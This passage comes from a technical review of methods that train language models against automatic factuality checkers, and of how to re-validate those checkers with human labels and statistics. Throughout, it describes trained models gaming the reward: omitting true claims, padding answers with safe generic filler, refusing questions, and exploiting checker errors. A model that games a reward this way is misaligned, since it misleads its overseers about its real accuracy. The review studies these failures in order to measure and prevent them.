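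The density term is often too small to change which answer is best. Suppose again that each claim is 95% likely to be true. A three-claim answer that gets the full density penalty earns 0.66 on average, and a rich ten-claim answer earns 0.60. The longer answer earns more only if the model is more accurate, as at 98% per claim, where it earns 0.82 and the shorter one earns 0.74. A refusal contains no claims that could be false, so it would presumably earn 0.8, which is more than a rich answer earns on average if its chance of being entirely correct is below 80%.

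The results fit this calculation. The table shows Qwen3-4B before and after training on the version that Wang and colleagues adopted. The last column is the product of the other two.

| | Claims per answer | Claims supported (%) | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7 → 75.7 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9 → 97.3 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| Questions about a given document | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6 → 93.1 | 7.1 → 3.9 |

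On biographies, where most of the original claims were wrong, the model removed errors and kept its supported claims. On LongFact, it lost about three supported claims for each unsupported one it removed. The density penalty did not prevent omission when the model was already fairly accurate. The researchers read the biography responses and found that the model had refused about 30% of the requests. Their measure of fully correct answers counts a refusal as correct, so much of its rise from 5% to 44% on biographies comes from refusals.

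Two other designs gave stronger incentives for detail. In the first, a judge was meant to compare the density of each answer with that of the original model's answer, ignoring accuracy. This did not increase the number of claims, perhaps because the judge still preferred shorter, more accurate answers. The second design rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. It produced longer answers but had the lowest accuracy of the three designs on all three benchmarks. Rewarding the number of claims directly brings back the incentive to add any claim the checker will accept.

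### A checklist of facts the model knows

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* replaces the raw count with a list of specific facts. Before training, the base model answers each question eight times. A checker compares the claims in these answers with Wikipedia and keeps the supported ones. A filter then removes duplicates and unimportant items, which leaves about 11 facts per question that the model can state.

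The main reward then has three parts:

- **Recall** is the share of the checklist that an answer states correctly.
- **Checklist precision** is the share of items stated correctly among those that the answer either states correctly or contradicts.
- **Truthfulness** is the average score that a separate reward model gives to all the claims in the answer, including those not on the checklist.

Smaller reward terms cover general quality, format and excessive length. Training needs no searches, so computing the reward takes 127 seconds per step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore.

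The researchers varied the weights for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Recall on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, assumes that a full answer has 32 supported claims. The last column shows the results of GPT-4.1 comparing LongFact answers with the base model's.

| Reward | Biography precision (%) | LongWiki recall (%) | LongWiki precision (%) | Preferred to base (%) |
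|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8 | 66.1 | 43.5 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 67.8 | 42.4 | 95.0 |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6 | 36.9 | 72.4 | 36.8 |
| Both | 61.2 | 68.1 | 55.2 | 94.6 |

When the reward measured only truthfulness, the model gained the most precision but lost nearly half of its recall. Adding the checklist restored the recall and kept part of the gain in precision. Among these designs, this result is the clearest evidence that a reward can prevent omission. The three-part reward also discourages refusals, because an answer with no claims gets nothing from any part.

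The checklist is less effective against filler. Claims outside the checklist do not raise recall, but safe ones still raise the truthfulness average. If an answer has ten claims with an average score of 0.70, adding ten generic claims that score 0.98 raises the average to 0.84. With the weights in the last row, this adds 0.07 to the reward, about as much as recalling three more facts from an 11-item checklist.

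A published example about the lawyer Amal Clooney shows both effects. The original model gave the wrong birth date, college and law school, and the tuned model corrected all three. But the tuned model's answer was much longer and included generic claims, such as that she often speaks at international forums and collaborates with international legal bodies.

The checker also still makes errors. The 14B truthfulness model was right about 83% of the time on a test with equal numbers of supported and refuted claims. Its training data left out about 115,000 claims that Wikipedia neither clearly supported nor refuted, over four times the number of refuted claims, so the model had no labels for the claims that are hardest to verify. The Qwen model and copy of Wikipedia used to produce the training labels were also used to judge most of the results, so any systematic errors would affect both the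 training and the evaluation.

### Reward models that assume the worst

A reward model that scores claims without looking up evidence will have to score some that are unfamiliar to it. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to recognize correct answers to trivia and exam questions, varying only the labels on unfamiliar examples. The reward models rated unfamiliar answers as correct when all the unfamiliar training examples were labeled "correct", and as incorrect when they were all labeled "incorrect".

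They argue that overestimates do more harm than underestimates. A reward model that accepts invented claims trains the language model to invent more, while one that rejects true claims only makes it lose some detail. This matches the results for the arithmetic verifiers described earlier, where false positives caused collapse and false negatives mostly caused delay.

The remedy is to train the reward model on the right data. Kang and colleagues compared two reward models based on Llama 2 7B. The standard one was trained on answers by GPT-3.5, which has learned many facts that Llama has not. The conservative one was trained on Llama's own answers, which are mostly wrong on subjects Llama has not learned. They labeled both sets of answers with FActScore, giving +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one.

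Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of GPT-3.5's claims about obscure subjects are true but only 20% of Llama's are. A reward model that cannot judge such a claim will tend to predict the average reward in its training data, which is +1 for GPT-3.5's claims and −2 for Llama's. The standard version, trained on GPT-3.5's data, would therefore reward Llama for inventing details about obscure subjects, while the conservative version, trained on Llama's data, would penalize it.

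In experiments on biographies and on plots of films and books, the standard reward model scored answers about unfamiliar subjects far too high, and the conservative one did not. Training with the conservative model produced far fewer false claims and about as many true ones.

The scoring rule also limits omission, because adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim has more than a 3/5 chance of being true, however accurate the rest of the answer is. But every accepted claim adds two points, even if it is vague or filler. The published examples do become less detailed on less familiar subjects. For the film *The Whales of August*, the tuned model wrote only that it is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine.

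FActScore provided both the training labels and the evaluation, so a conservative reward model would reproduce FActScore's mistakes and the results would not show them. A conservative reward model may also protect less against gaming as training continues, because it learned from answers written before reinforcement learning changed the language model's style.

### Marking doubtful steps before answering

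Luo and colleagues' calibration-aware generation uses a factuality metric to prepare training examples instead of rewarding the model's attempts. The model first writes its reasoning and an answer. VeriScore checks each sentence of the reasoning, and a sentence counts as reliable if the evidence supports at least a set share of its claims. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer so that its facts come only from reliable sentences. The model learns to reproduce the reasoning, the reliability labels and the revised answer. In a second stage for smaller models, a larger model trained this way corrects their own outputs.

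This design makes it harder for the model to discover and repeat the checker's mistakes. The model is never rewarded for its own high-scoring answers, so repeated rewards cannot reinforce a trick it finds by accident. The mistakes still enter the training data, because GPT-5 keeps false claims that VeriScore accepts and removes true claims that VeriScore rejects.

For Qwen3-8B, the supervised stage raised precision from 60.2% to 70.8% and lowered recall from 79.4% to 73.1%. After the second stage, precision was 69.7%, recall was 76.8%, and F1@K was 70.6, up from 65.6 originally. Removing either the labels or the revised answers from the training data lowered scores for both models tested. The labels also affect what the model writes, since answers became longer when the researchers changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable" and shorter when they did the opposite.

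The threshold controls how much the model leaves out. Among values from 0.2 to 0.6, F1@K was highest at about 0.4 to 0.5. Lower thresholds allowed more errors, and higher ones removed useful information. In the researchers' analysis, a threshold of 0.4 is right if a false claim does two thirds as much harm as a true one does good. Users who consider errors more harmful than that would need a higher threshold, even though it lowers F1@K.

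The recall figures may understate omission. The answers became 56% to 63% shorter, but an answer that falls from 2K supported claims to K still has a recall of 1, even though it has lost half of its correct content. Luo and colleagues set K to the median across models, so about half of all answers start at or above it.

The method does not address filler or vagueness either. A generic sentence counts as reliable if the evidence supports it, and the instructions let GPT-5 soften a doubtful claim instead of removing it.

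## What independent judges and human checks found in tuned models

Most of the gains described so far are in automatic scores, and many experiments used the same metric, or a closely related one, both to reward the model and to evaluate it. A higher score could then mean that the model became more truthful, or only that it learned to score well on the metric. To find out which, some researchers have asked people to check a tuned model's answers, and others have scored the answers with an automatic judge not used in training.

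### An early test with human fact-checkers

Tian and colleagues did both in 2023. Their training pairs came from biographies of the 296 people and from answers to questions about 150 common medical conditions. They asked six questions about each condition and sampled six answers to each question, which gives up to 13,500 medical pairs. They kept another 59 people and 50 conditions for testing. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train two 7-billion-parameter Llama models on the sampled answers. They then used DPO to make two versions of each model, one trained on pairs ranked by FActScore and the other on pairs ranked by a model's confidence.

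The table gives the average number of claims per answer that FActScore judged correct and incorrect. For medical answers, a claim counted as correct only if GPT-3.5 also judged it relevant. The researchers skipped the relevance check for biographies because nearly every claim in them was relevant.

| | Biographies, correct | Biographies, incorrect | Medical, correct | Medical, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
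| Llama-1, supervised stage only | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| – tuned on FActScore | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| – tuned on confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama-2, supervised stage only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| – tuned on FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| – tuned on confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Tuning on FActScore reduced incorrect claims in all four comparisons and never reduced correct ones, so omission cannot explain these improvements. Tuning on confidence gave less consistent results. The Llama-1 biographies lost about three correct claims along with nine incorrect ones, and the Llama-1 medical answers gained both correct and incorrect claims.

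These counts come from the same metric that ranked the training pairs, and tuning had also made the models' sentences plainer and less conversational. Tian and colleagues therefore recruited paid participants through the website Prolific. Each participant received a prompt, an answer and the title of a Wikipedia article to check it against, then counted the total facts and the incorrect facts in the answer. The answers came from Llama-1 before and after tuning on FActScore. The table gives the percentage of facts that participants judged correct.

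| | Before tuning | After tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, people | 58.2 | 84.6 | +26.4 |
| Biographies, FActScore | 66.9 | 92.1 | +25.2 |
| Medical questions, people | 66.2 | 83.8 | +17.6 |
| Medical questions, FActScore | 53.4 | 80.6 | +27.2 |

On both tasks, the share of facts that people judged incorrect fell by more than half. This is good evidence that tuning made the answers more accurate and did not merely exploit the checker.

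#### What the totals say about agreement

The participants counted facts themselves instead of labeling the checker's claims, so no claim has both a human and an automatic verdict. The check therefore does not measure agreement on individual claims, and the two totals can match even when the verdicts differ. Tian and colleagues also report only the percentages, so it is unclear whether people found as many correct facts after tuning as before.

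If people and FActScore counted the same claims, and the people were right, the totals imply that the checker accepted a larger share of the true claims, the false claims or both on medical questions than it had before. As before, the score is b + (a − b)p, where p is the share of claims that are true, and a and b are the shares of true and false claims that the checker accepts. If a and b stay the same, the score cannot rise by more than p does, since a − b is at most 1. On medical questions, the score rose by 9.6 points more than p did.

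On biographies, the two rises are nearly equal, but constant error rates do not fit these figures either, because they would require the checker to accept 107% of true claims. After tuning, people rejected 15.4% of the facts and FActScore rejected only 7.9%, so FActScore must have accepted at least 49% of the facts that people rejected. Before tuning, that minimum was 21%. Training may have removed mainly the errors that the checker catches, as it may have in the summaries that people rated for Roit and colleagues.

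In one of the published biographies, the tuned model wrote that Greta Gerwig received an Oscar nomination for Best Actress for her performance in *Lady Bird*. Gerwig directed the film, and her nominations were for directing and writing. A checker that finds Gerwig, the film and an Oscar nomination in the same passage might well accept the claim, though Tian and colleagues do not report whether FActScore accepted it.

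These inferences about a and b are tentative. People may divide a text into facts differently from an extraction model, and Tian and colleagues do not say how many answers the participants checked. The FActScore values in the human check also differ from those in the main results for the same two models. In the main results, precision rose from 56.8% to 81.2% on biographies and from 63.0% to 70.7% on medical questions. The medical gain was therefore 7.7 points in the main results, but 27.2 in the human check. The relevance rule cannot explain this difference, because it can only lower a score and the starting model scored higher in the main results. The human check probably used a different and smaller set of answers. The difference leaves the size of the medical gain quite uncertain, although the human judgments and FActScore both showed a gain.

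### What a second automatic judge adds

Tian and colleagues also had GPT-4 count the errors in each answer. Its average counts correlated closely with FActScore's, and they also fell after tuning on FActScore. A second automatic judge costs far less than human fact-checking, but it is useful only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first.

Suppose that after training, 20 of every 100 claims are false claims that the training checker accepts. A judge with unrelated weaknesses might accept only two of those 20, so its score would be about 18 points lower than the checker's and the problem would be obvious. A judge with mostly the same weaknesses might accept 16, so its score would be only four points lower, and readers could mistake that small gap for confirmation that the metric still works.

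Xilun Chen and colleagues deliberately used different judges for training and evaluation. During training, Llama-3.3-70B extracted and verified the claims, and Llama-3.1-8B compared the answers for quality. During evaluation, the original VeriScore extracted and verified the claims with its own fine-tuned models, and GPT-4o compared the answers for quality. The 23.1-point gain in precision and the 54.4% win rate both come from the evaluation judges.

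This makes it unlikely that the tuned model learned only to exploit quirks of Llama-3.3-70B. But both versions of VeriScore take their evidence from Google Search and don't measure relevance, so they share the weaknesses described earlier. Both may count a false statement as supported if it is common on the web. The quality judges differ more, since GPT-4o is a much stronger model from a different company. But both judges may still give higher scores to the same features of an answer even when those features don't make it more useful.

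Xilun Chen and colleagues describe the separate judges as only partial evidence against overfitting. They list the lack of human validation as a limitation and attribute it to the cost, which they put at $4 per answer. Checking 100 answers from the original model and 100 from the tuned one would have cost $800, a small sum for a project that trained on 40 high-end GPUs. Human labels would have been among the most informative here, because the experiment produced one of the largest gains from online training against a claim-based metric.

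### Five methods on one benchmark

Another group can also check the methods by repeating the training and scoring all the results in the same way. Amatya and colleagues did this in 2026 for five methods: KnowRL, FAITH, FactAlign, FLAME and the VeriScore-based reward of Xilun Chen and colleagues. They first rebuilt each method in its original setup, and none fully reproduced its published results.

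*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) shows why it helps to measure more than factuality. It trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on two sets of preference pairs, one ranked by factual precision and the other by how well the answers followed instructions. Compared with training on the instruction-following pairs alone, FLAME raised FActScore on biographies from 42.3 to 47.9. On general requests, a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers 51.2% of the time, so the gain did not appear to reduce helpfulness. When Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce these results, FActScore rose from 51.6 to 54.2, but the win rate was only 37.7%. They had to replace the unreleased reward models and a retired version of the judge, and they trained each model only once, so they could not isolate the cause of the difference.

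They then applied all five methods to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. VeriScore graded the long answers, which were biographies and responses to the factual requests in Alpaca-Fact. GPT-4o graded the short ones, which came from SimpleQA and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the table, "supported" is the number of supported claims per answer, and the other columns are percentages.

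| | Biographies, supported | Biographies, precision | Alpaca-Fact, supported | Alpaca-Fact, precision | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, refused | TruthfulQA, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 12.0 | 35.1 | 19.9 | 61.8 | 3.4 | 81.2 | 41.6 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8 | 18.2 | 62.1 | 3.2 | 85.1 | 42.4 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3 | 18.1 | 59.8 | 3.2 | 81.3 | 43.5 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1 | 20.8 | 58.2 | 3.2 | 82.2 | 40.3 |
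| VeriScore-based reward | 10.1 | 34.2 | 17.6 | 62.4 | 5.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 17.0 |

No method improved substantially on the untrained model. FAITH's significant gain in precision on biographies came from giving answers of a few words. The only other significant gain was the small rise in relevance-filtered F1@K described earlier, which depended on the choice of K.

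Some of the apparent gains on short questions are also misleading. The model trained on the VeriScore-based reward answered 52 of 1,000 SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 34 for the untrained model. But it refused only half as often, so its wrong answers rose from 154 to 534. On TruthfulQA, refusals instead rose from 10.8% to 36.8%, and the model lost about 150 correct answers while avoiding only about 60 wrong ones.

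Reinforcement learning did not cause these changes. After the supervised stage alone, the same model already refused 41.6% of SimpleQA questions and answered only 23.6% of TruthfulQA questions correctly. In general, reinforcement learning changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points, and precision and F1@K on long answers by less than three points. None of these differences was significant.

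#### How much the null result can show

Amatya and colleagues used smaller training budgets than the original papers and trained only small sets of added weights. In their first reproduction, which used about a tenth of the original training steps, the VeriScore-based reward raised precision by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, compared with published gains of 21.2 and 19.5. They also ran each method only once on the common benchmark, so the variation between runs is unknown.

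The test of FLAME was not quite fair either. FLAME takes its supervised answers to factual questions from the model being trained, because Lin and colleagues argue that training a model on unfamiliar facts makes it hallucinate more. On the common benchmark, those answers came from Llama-2 70B, a different and much larger model.

The benchmark is therefore good evidence that the methods do not give reliable gains on a small budget. It is much weaker evidence about whether VeriScore stays valid under heavy optimization, because the final training stage hardly changed these models.

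#### Scoring each model with the other methods' rewards

If training has made answers more truthful, other factuality rewards should usually rise along with the one used in training. Amatya and colleagues tested this by scoring every model's answers with every method's reward. The table shows whether each score was significantly higher or lower than the untrained model's, with a dash where there was no significant difference.

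| Answers from | FLAME reward | FactAlign reward | KnowRL reward | VeriScore-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | lower | lower | higher | – |
| FactAlign | – | higher | – | – |
| KnowRL | lower | – | – | – |
| VeriScore-based reward | lower | lower | lower | higher |

Only two of the four models scored higher on their own reward, and neither scored significantly higher on any other reward. FLAME's answers scored lower than the untrained model's on FLAME's reward. There were no significant differences on FAITH's reward, and FAITH's one-word answers were too short to include.

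In the most striking result, the model trained on the VeriScore-based reward scored 1.03 points above the untrained model on that reward. The difference came only from the reward's format rule, so it is not evidence of greater truthfulness. The untrained model never learned to write the required markers, so all its answers received −1, as did those of the other models.

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards credit length, format or brevity instead of factuality. The format result clearly supports this, but the others are harder to interpret. For three of the rewards, the researchers divided the scores by answer length, so under a precision-based reward, doubling an answer's length at the same precision would halve its score. There is also little for these comparisons to detect in models that training barely changed. Running the same test on the fully trained model of Xilun Chen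 and colleagues, with the format check switched off, would be more informative.

The choice of judge also affected scores on the short answers. When Amatya and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels changed, and the untrained model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6%. But the large losses remained. The model trained on the VeriScore-based reward scored 18.5 points below the untrained one with the first judge and 17.2 points below with the second. Agreement between two judges is stronger evidence for a gap of this size than for a gain of one or two points.

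### Human labels for 300 claims

To test VeriScore itself, two of the researchers labeled 300 claims, 50 each from the untrained model and the five tuned ones, with no more than one claim per answer. VeriScore had accepted half of the claims and rejected the other half, and each half was split evenly between relevant and irrelevant claims. For each claim, the researchers saw the prompt, the surrounding sentences and up to ten search results, but not the automatic labels. They judged only whether the search results supported the claim, without using their own knowledge.

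VeriScore matched one annotator on 80% of claims and the other on 75%. Where the annotators agreed with each other, it matched them on 84%. Of these claims, the annotators confirmed 97% of those VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of its rejections. These rates imply that it wrongly accepted about four claims and wrongly rejected about 28.

Since VeriScore rejects most claims in biographies, the effect there could be large. If it accepts 35% of the claims, as it did for the untrained model, the same rates would put the share that the search results support at about 57%:

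$$0.35 \times 0.97 + 0.65 \times 0.35 \approx 0.57$$

This estimate is rough because it applies rates from a deliberately balanced sample to ordinary biographies and ignores the claims the annotators disagreed on. But it supports the researchers' view that VeriScore's precision scores are, if anything, too low. As with the arithmetic verifiers, wrongful rejections should do less harm in training than wrongful acceptances.

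The Wikipedia-based checker made a different mix of errors. The annotators agreed with 76% of its acceptances and 78% of its rejections. Its less reliable verdicts weaken the earlier finding that two tuned models overtook the untrained one when Wikipedia replaced web search.

#### What pooled agreement can hide

The published agreement figures combine all six models, so they do not show whether training changed VeriScore's accuracy. VeriScore could have been equally accurate on all six, or it could have matched the consensus on 94% of the untrained model's claims and 82% of each tuned model's. Either way, the average would be 84%. Separate figures would be based on only about 34 consensus claims per model, too few to detect anything but a large change.

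The annotators also saw only the search results they were given. If the search missed the relevant page, or returned one that repeats a common mistake, the annotators and VeriScore would tend to reach the same wrong verdict. The audit therefore tests how well VeriScore judges claims against the search results, but not whether those results are complete or accurate.

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic verdicts with human ones on scientific claims by two models, neither of which the researchers had trained against the metric. VeriScore matched people on 69% of claims (kappa 0.27), and a version of FActScore that used survey papers as evidence matched them on 61% (kappa 0.05). The annotators relied mainly on VeriScore's search snippets, so its lead may reflect shared evidence, a concern the paper also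 raises. The annotators agreed with each other on only 72% of claims (kappa 0.30), so a fall in agreement between a metric and people after training could also come from a shift toward subjects that people find hard to judge.

#### Checking whether a reward ranks answers correctly

Lin and colleagues tested how well FLAME's checker ranks answers, which is closer to what training requires. They took existing model answers in which people had marked the errors, and compared the ranking by human error counts with the ranking by the checker's error counts. For the best version of the checker, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.34. Kendall's τ is the share of answer pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, 0.34 means that the checker put about 67% of pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 50% for random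 guessing.

That is a modest result for a reward, and it may not carry over to training. Long answers tend to contain more errors, so some of the correlation could come from length. The training reward used the share of correct claims instead of the number of errors, and it compared different answers to the same prompt. The labeled answers also came from other models, so the test could not show how well the checker ranked answers from a model after FLAME's training.

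### OpenAI's check of its own grader

Companies that train large models also use automatic factuality graders and sometimes describe how they validated them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes one such grader, a language model with web access that looked for factual errors in answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. People independently judged the claims the grader had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI's staff then examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people had.

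This shows that human labels can be wrong too. But inspecting disagreements cannot reveal mistakes that the grader and the annotators share. OpenAI does not report kappa, the number of claims, or separate agreement figures for the old and new models. In describing how it trained GPT-5 to hallucinate less, it also does not say whether the reward resembled this grader, so we cannot tell from the 75% figure what happens to a metric when models are trained to score well on it.

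The results are from OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The last column shows approximate values calculated from the other published figures.

| | Incorrect claims (%) | Answers with a major error (%) | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 0.3 |
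| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 | 0.6 |

Counting correct claims as well as incorrect ones helps show whether a model makes fewer errors by leaving information out. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made about 0.8 fewer incorrect claims per answer than o3 and 0.5 fewer correct ones, so most of its improvement came from removing errors. The fast version had a much worse tradeoff, with about 0.4 fewer incorrect claims than GPT-4o but 0.9 fewer correct ones. However, the GPT-5 models are not tuned copies of the older ones, so factuality training may not have caused either difference.

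The 75% agreement between the grader and people may not hold for ordinary claims. The grader marked at most about 13% of claims as incorrect for any model in the chart. If the validation claims were typical, 25% disagreement would require people to have rejected claims that the grader accepted in at least about 12% of all cases. That is hard to reconcile with a grader that usually finds more errors than people do. The validation sample may have contained an unusually large share of claims that the grader had flagged, in which case agreement on ordinary claims could be quite different from 75%.

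For LongFact and the FActScore biographies, OpenAI used o3 as the grader. It listed only the claims relevant to each prompt, so off-topic filler earned no credit, then checked them in groups of ten with a browsing tool. By this measure, the reasoning version of GPT-5 made over five times fewer errors than o3. If o3 tends to accept false claims that it would make itself, that bias would have favored o3's answers, so it cannot explain GPT-5's lead. However, the figure for agreement with humans applies to OpenAI's grader for ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI gives no such figure for this grader. In a later addendum on sensitive conversations, OpenAI reported SimpleQA results and referred readers to the original system card for its newer hallucination tests.

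## How to re-validate a metric after training

To find out whether training has made a checker less reliable, someone has to label answers from the same model before and after training and calculate the checker's error rates separately for each set. Tian and colleagues' human check can't show this because it compared only totals, and neither can Amatya and colleagues' audit, which reported one agreement figure for six models together.

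### Collecting the labels

Both versions of the model should answer the same prompts with the same settings, and none of the prompts should come from the training data. Otherwise, the checker's accuracy could change just because one version had easier subjects. A third version, saved after the supervised stage, is worth including because that stage alone can change answers a great deal.

The same annotator should check every version's answer to a prompt, in random order. Min and colleagues grouped three models' answers this way to save time. The grouping also prevents a strict annotator from lowering only one model's results.

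Annotators should not know which version of the model wrote an answer or what the checker decided. Any formatting that the model learned in training should be removed, since it would reveal the version. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites evidence that an assertive tone changes how many errors people notice. In its own tests on long factual answers, an automatic fact-checking agent matched the reference labels more often than human annotators did. Annotators therefore need time and good evidence before their labels can serve as the standard.

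#### Support

Annotators should label the claims the checker extracted instead of counting facts themselves, because people often divide text differently from the checker. In Min and colleagues' study, experts split 18% of the extracted claims and merged 34%.

Each claim needs one label for whether the checker's own evidence supports it and another for whether evidence from an independent search does. If the checker rejected a claim that its own evidence supports, its verdict was wrong. If only the independent search supports the claim, the checker's search failed.

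Amatya and colleagues also let annotators answer "cannot tell from evidence", and the analysis should keep those answers separate. Such answers can be common even when annotators have plenty to read. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three annotators check claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Each claim came with about nine web pages. The final labels were 929 supported, 250 refuted and 559 unresolved, so precision is 53% if the unresolved claims count as false and 86% if they count as true.

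The labels also need to judge every answer against the facts as of the same date. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time. If annotators labeled the original model's answers months before the tuned model's, some of the apparent change could come from events in between.

#### Relevance, specificity and missed claims

Niwa and colleagues sorted claims by relevance into direct answers to the question (25%), supplementary claims (65%) and irrelevant ones (9%). They tested six language models as fact-checkers. All six were less accurate on direct answers than on supplementary claims, by 4 to 12 points, although the difference was significant for only three. Sonnet 5 was the most accurate overall, at 74.6%, but on direct answers it scored 67.0%, below GPT-5.1's 70.7%. A checker's overall accuracy could therefore hold steady after training while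 its verdicts on the most important claims got worse.

Annotators can judge specificity most easily by comparing statements about the same fact, such as a founding date, from the model before and after tuning, and marking which is more specific. If the tuned model's statements are usually vaguer, some of its gain in precision came from giving less detail.

The extraction model may also miss claims, and checking labels on only the claims it extracted won't detect this. *FactReview* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing scientific papers, offers a way to measure these omissions. The researchers pooled the claims that people and the system found in each paper, removed duplicates, and asked participants to judge the pooled claims without knowing who had found each one. On average, people found 68% of the pooled claims and the system found 88%, so one person's list would have been a poor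 standard.

A similar pool can measure omissions. It would combine the supported, relevant claims from both versions' answers to a prompt with anything else the annotators consider essential. Comparing the share of the pool in each answer then shows whether training made the model leave out useful facts.

### Why one agreement figure misleads

Suppose that 97% of the claims a checker accepts are in fact supported, and so are 35% of those it rejects, as in Amatya and colleagues' audit. Training then raises the score from 35% to 70%. If neither rate changes, true precision and agreement after training are

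$$0.70 \times 0.97 + 0.30 \times 0.35 = 0.78, \qquad 0.70 \times 0.97 + 0.30 \times 0.65 = 0.87$$

The same calculation for the original model gives 0.57 and 0.76. The table also includes a case where the checker's acceptances become less reliable. All figures are percentages.

| | Score | Accepted claims that are supported | Rejected claims that are supported | True precision | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
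| Before training | 35 | 97 | 35 | 57 | 76 |
| After, same two rates | 70 | 97 | 35 | 78 | 87 |
| After, less reliable acceptances | 70 | 81 | 35 | 67 | 76 |

In the second row, agreement rises by 11 points, but an accepted claim is no more trustworthy than before. Agreement rises because the checker was always more reliable when accepting claims than when rejecting them, and it now accepts twice as many. In the third row, wrongly accepted claims have risen from 1% to 13% of all claims, but someone who looked only at agreement would miss the damage because agreement is the same as before training.

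The gains are more informative, because the score rises by 35 points in both cases while true precision rises by about 22 points in one and 10 in the other. If people confirmed only 66% of the accepted claims after training, the model would be no more truthful than before, even though its score had doubled.

Training may change either rate in the table, so both have to be measured with labels for each version. The same labels should be used to calculate the rates a and b used earlier, the shares of true and false claims that the checker accepts, because these can change even when the two rates in the table do not. Between the first two rows, a rises from 60% to 87% and b from 2% to 10%. If a and b had stayed the same, the score could not have passed 60%, however truthful the model became.

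### Correcting a score with human labels

If a and b are known, anyone can work backward from a score to the true precision:

$$p = \frac{\text{score} - b}{a - b}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both rates from a set of answers that people and the judge have each labeled. Rates estimated on the original model may not hold after training. In the example above, reusing them would give the tuned model a precision of 118%, an obvious sign that the rates had changed. If the score had risen less, the result would be just as wrong but look plausible.

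*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how misleading shared error rates can be. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at distinguishing right from wrong answers for Gemma (a − b was 0.09) than for Qwen (0.38).

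Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better. Only prediction-powered inference, which also needs separate human labels for each model, ranked the models correctly. It takes the average human label on a sample of a model's answers and adjusts it according to how the judge's scores on the remaining answers differ from its scores on the sample. But it put Gemma 15 points ahead, with an interval from 6 to 24 points that did not include the true value, so the labels did not fully correct for such a weak judge.

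A judge can also miss a real difference even when its scores correlate closely with human ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a worked example in which a judge's scores showed no difference between two versions of a system prompt on 60 test items. The scores had a 0.83 correlation with human scores, but a length-related bias affected the two versions differently. Correcting for this bias with a randomly chosen set of human labels showed that the new version was better. Factuality training often changes length too, so a high overall correlation is not enough to re-validate a metric.

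Godbole and Jia tested the formula by taking error rates from one system and applying them to five others. Average error fell on one of four datasets, from 14.4 to 7.2 points, and rose on the other three. The results were worst when the rates came from the system with the fewest errors, because it had too few unsupported claims to estimate b well. A successfully tuned model has the same problem. Adjusting the checker's cutoff on labeled examples, so that its error rate matched the human one, reduced the average error on all four datasets.

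### How many claims to label

Small samples are enough to catch only large changes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a proportion p from n independent observations as

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 50 claims and 85% agreement, the standard error is 5 points, so the 95% margin of error is about ±10 points. For the difference between two models with 50 claims each, the margin is ±14 points.

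To detect a fall in agreement from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding it if it is real, each model needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

claims, at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 85% to 80%, that is about 900 claims per model. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, automates this kind of calculation.

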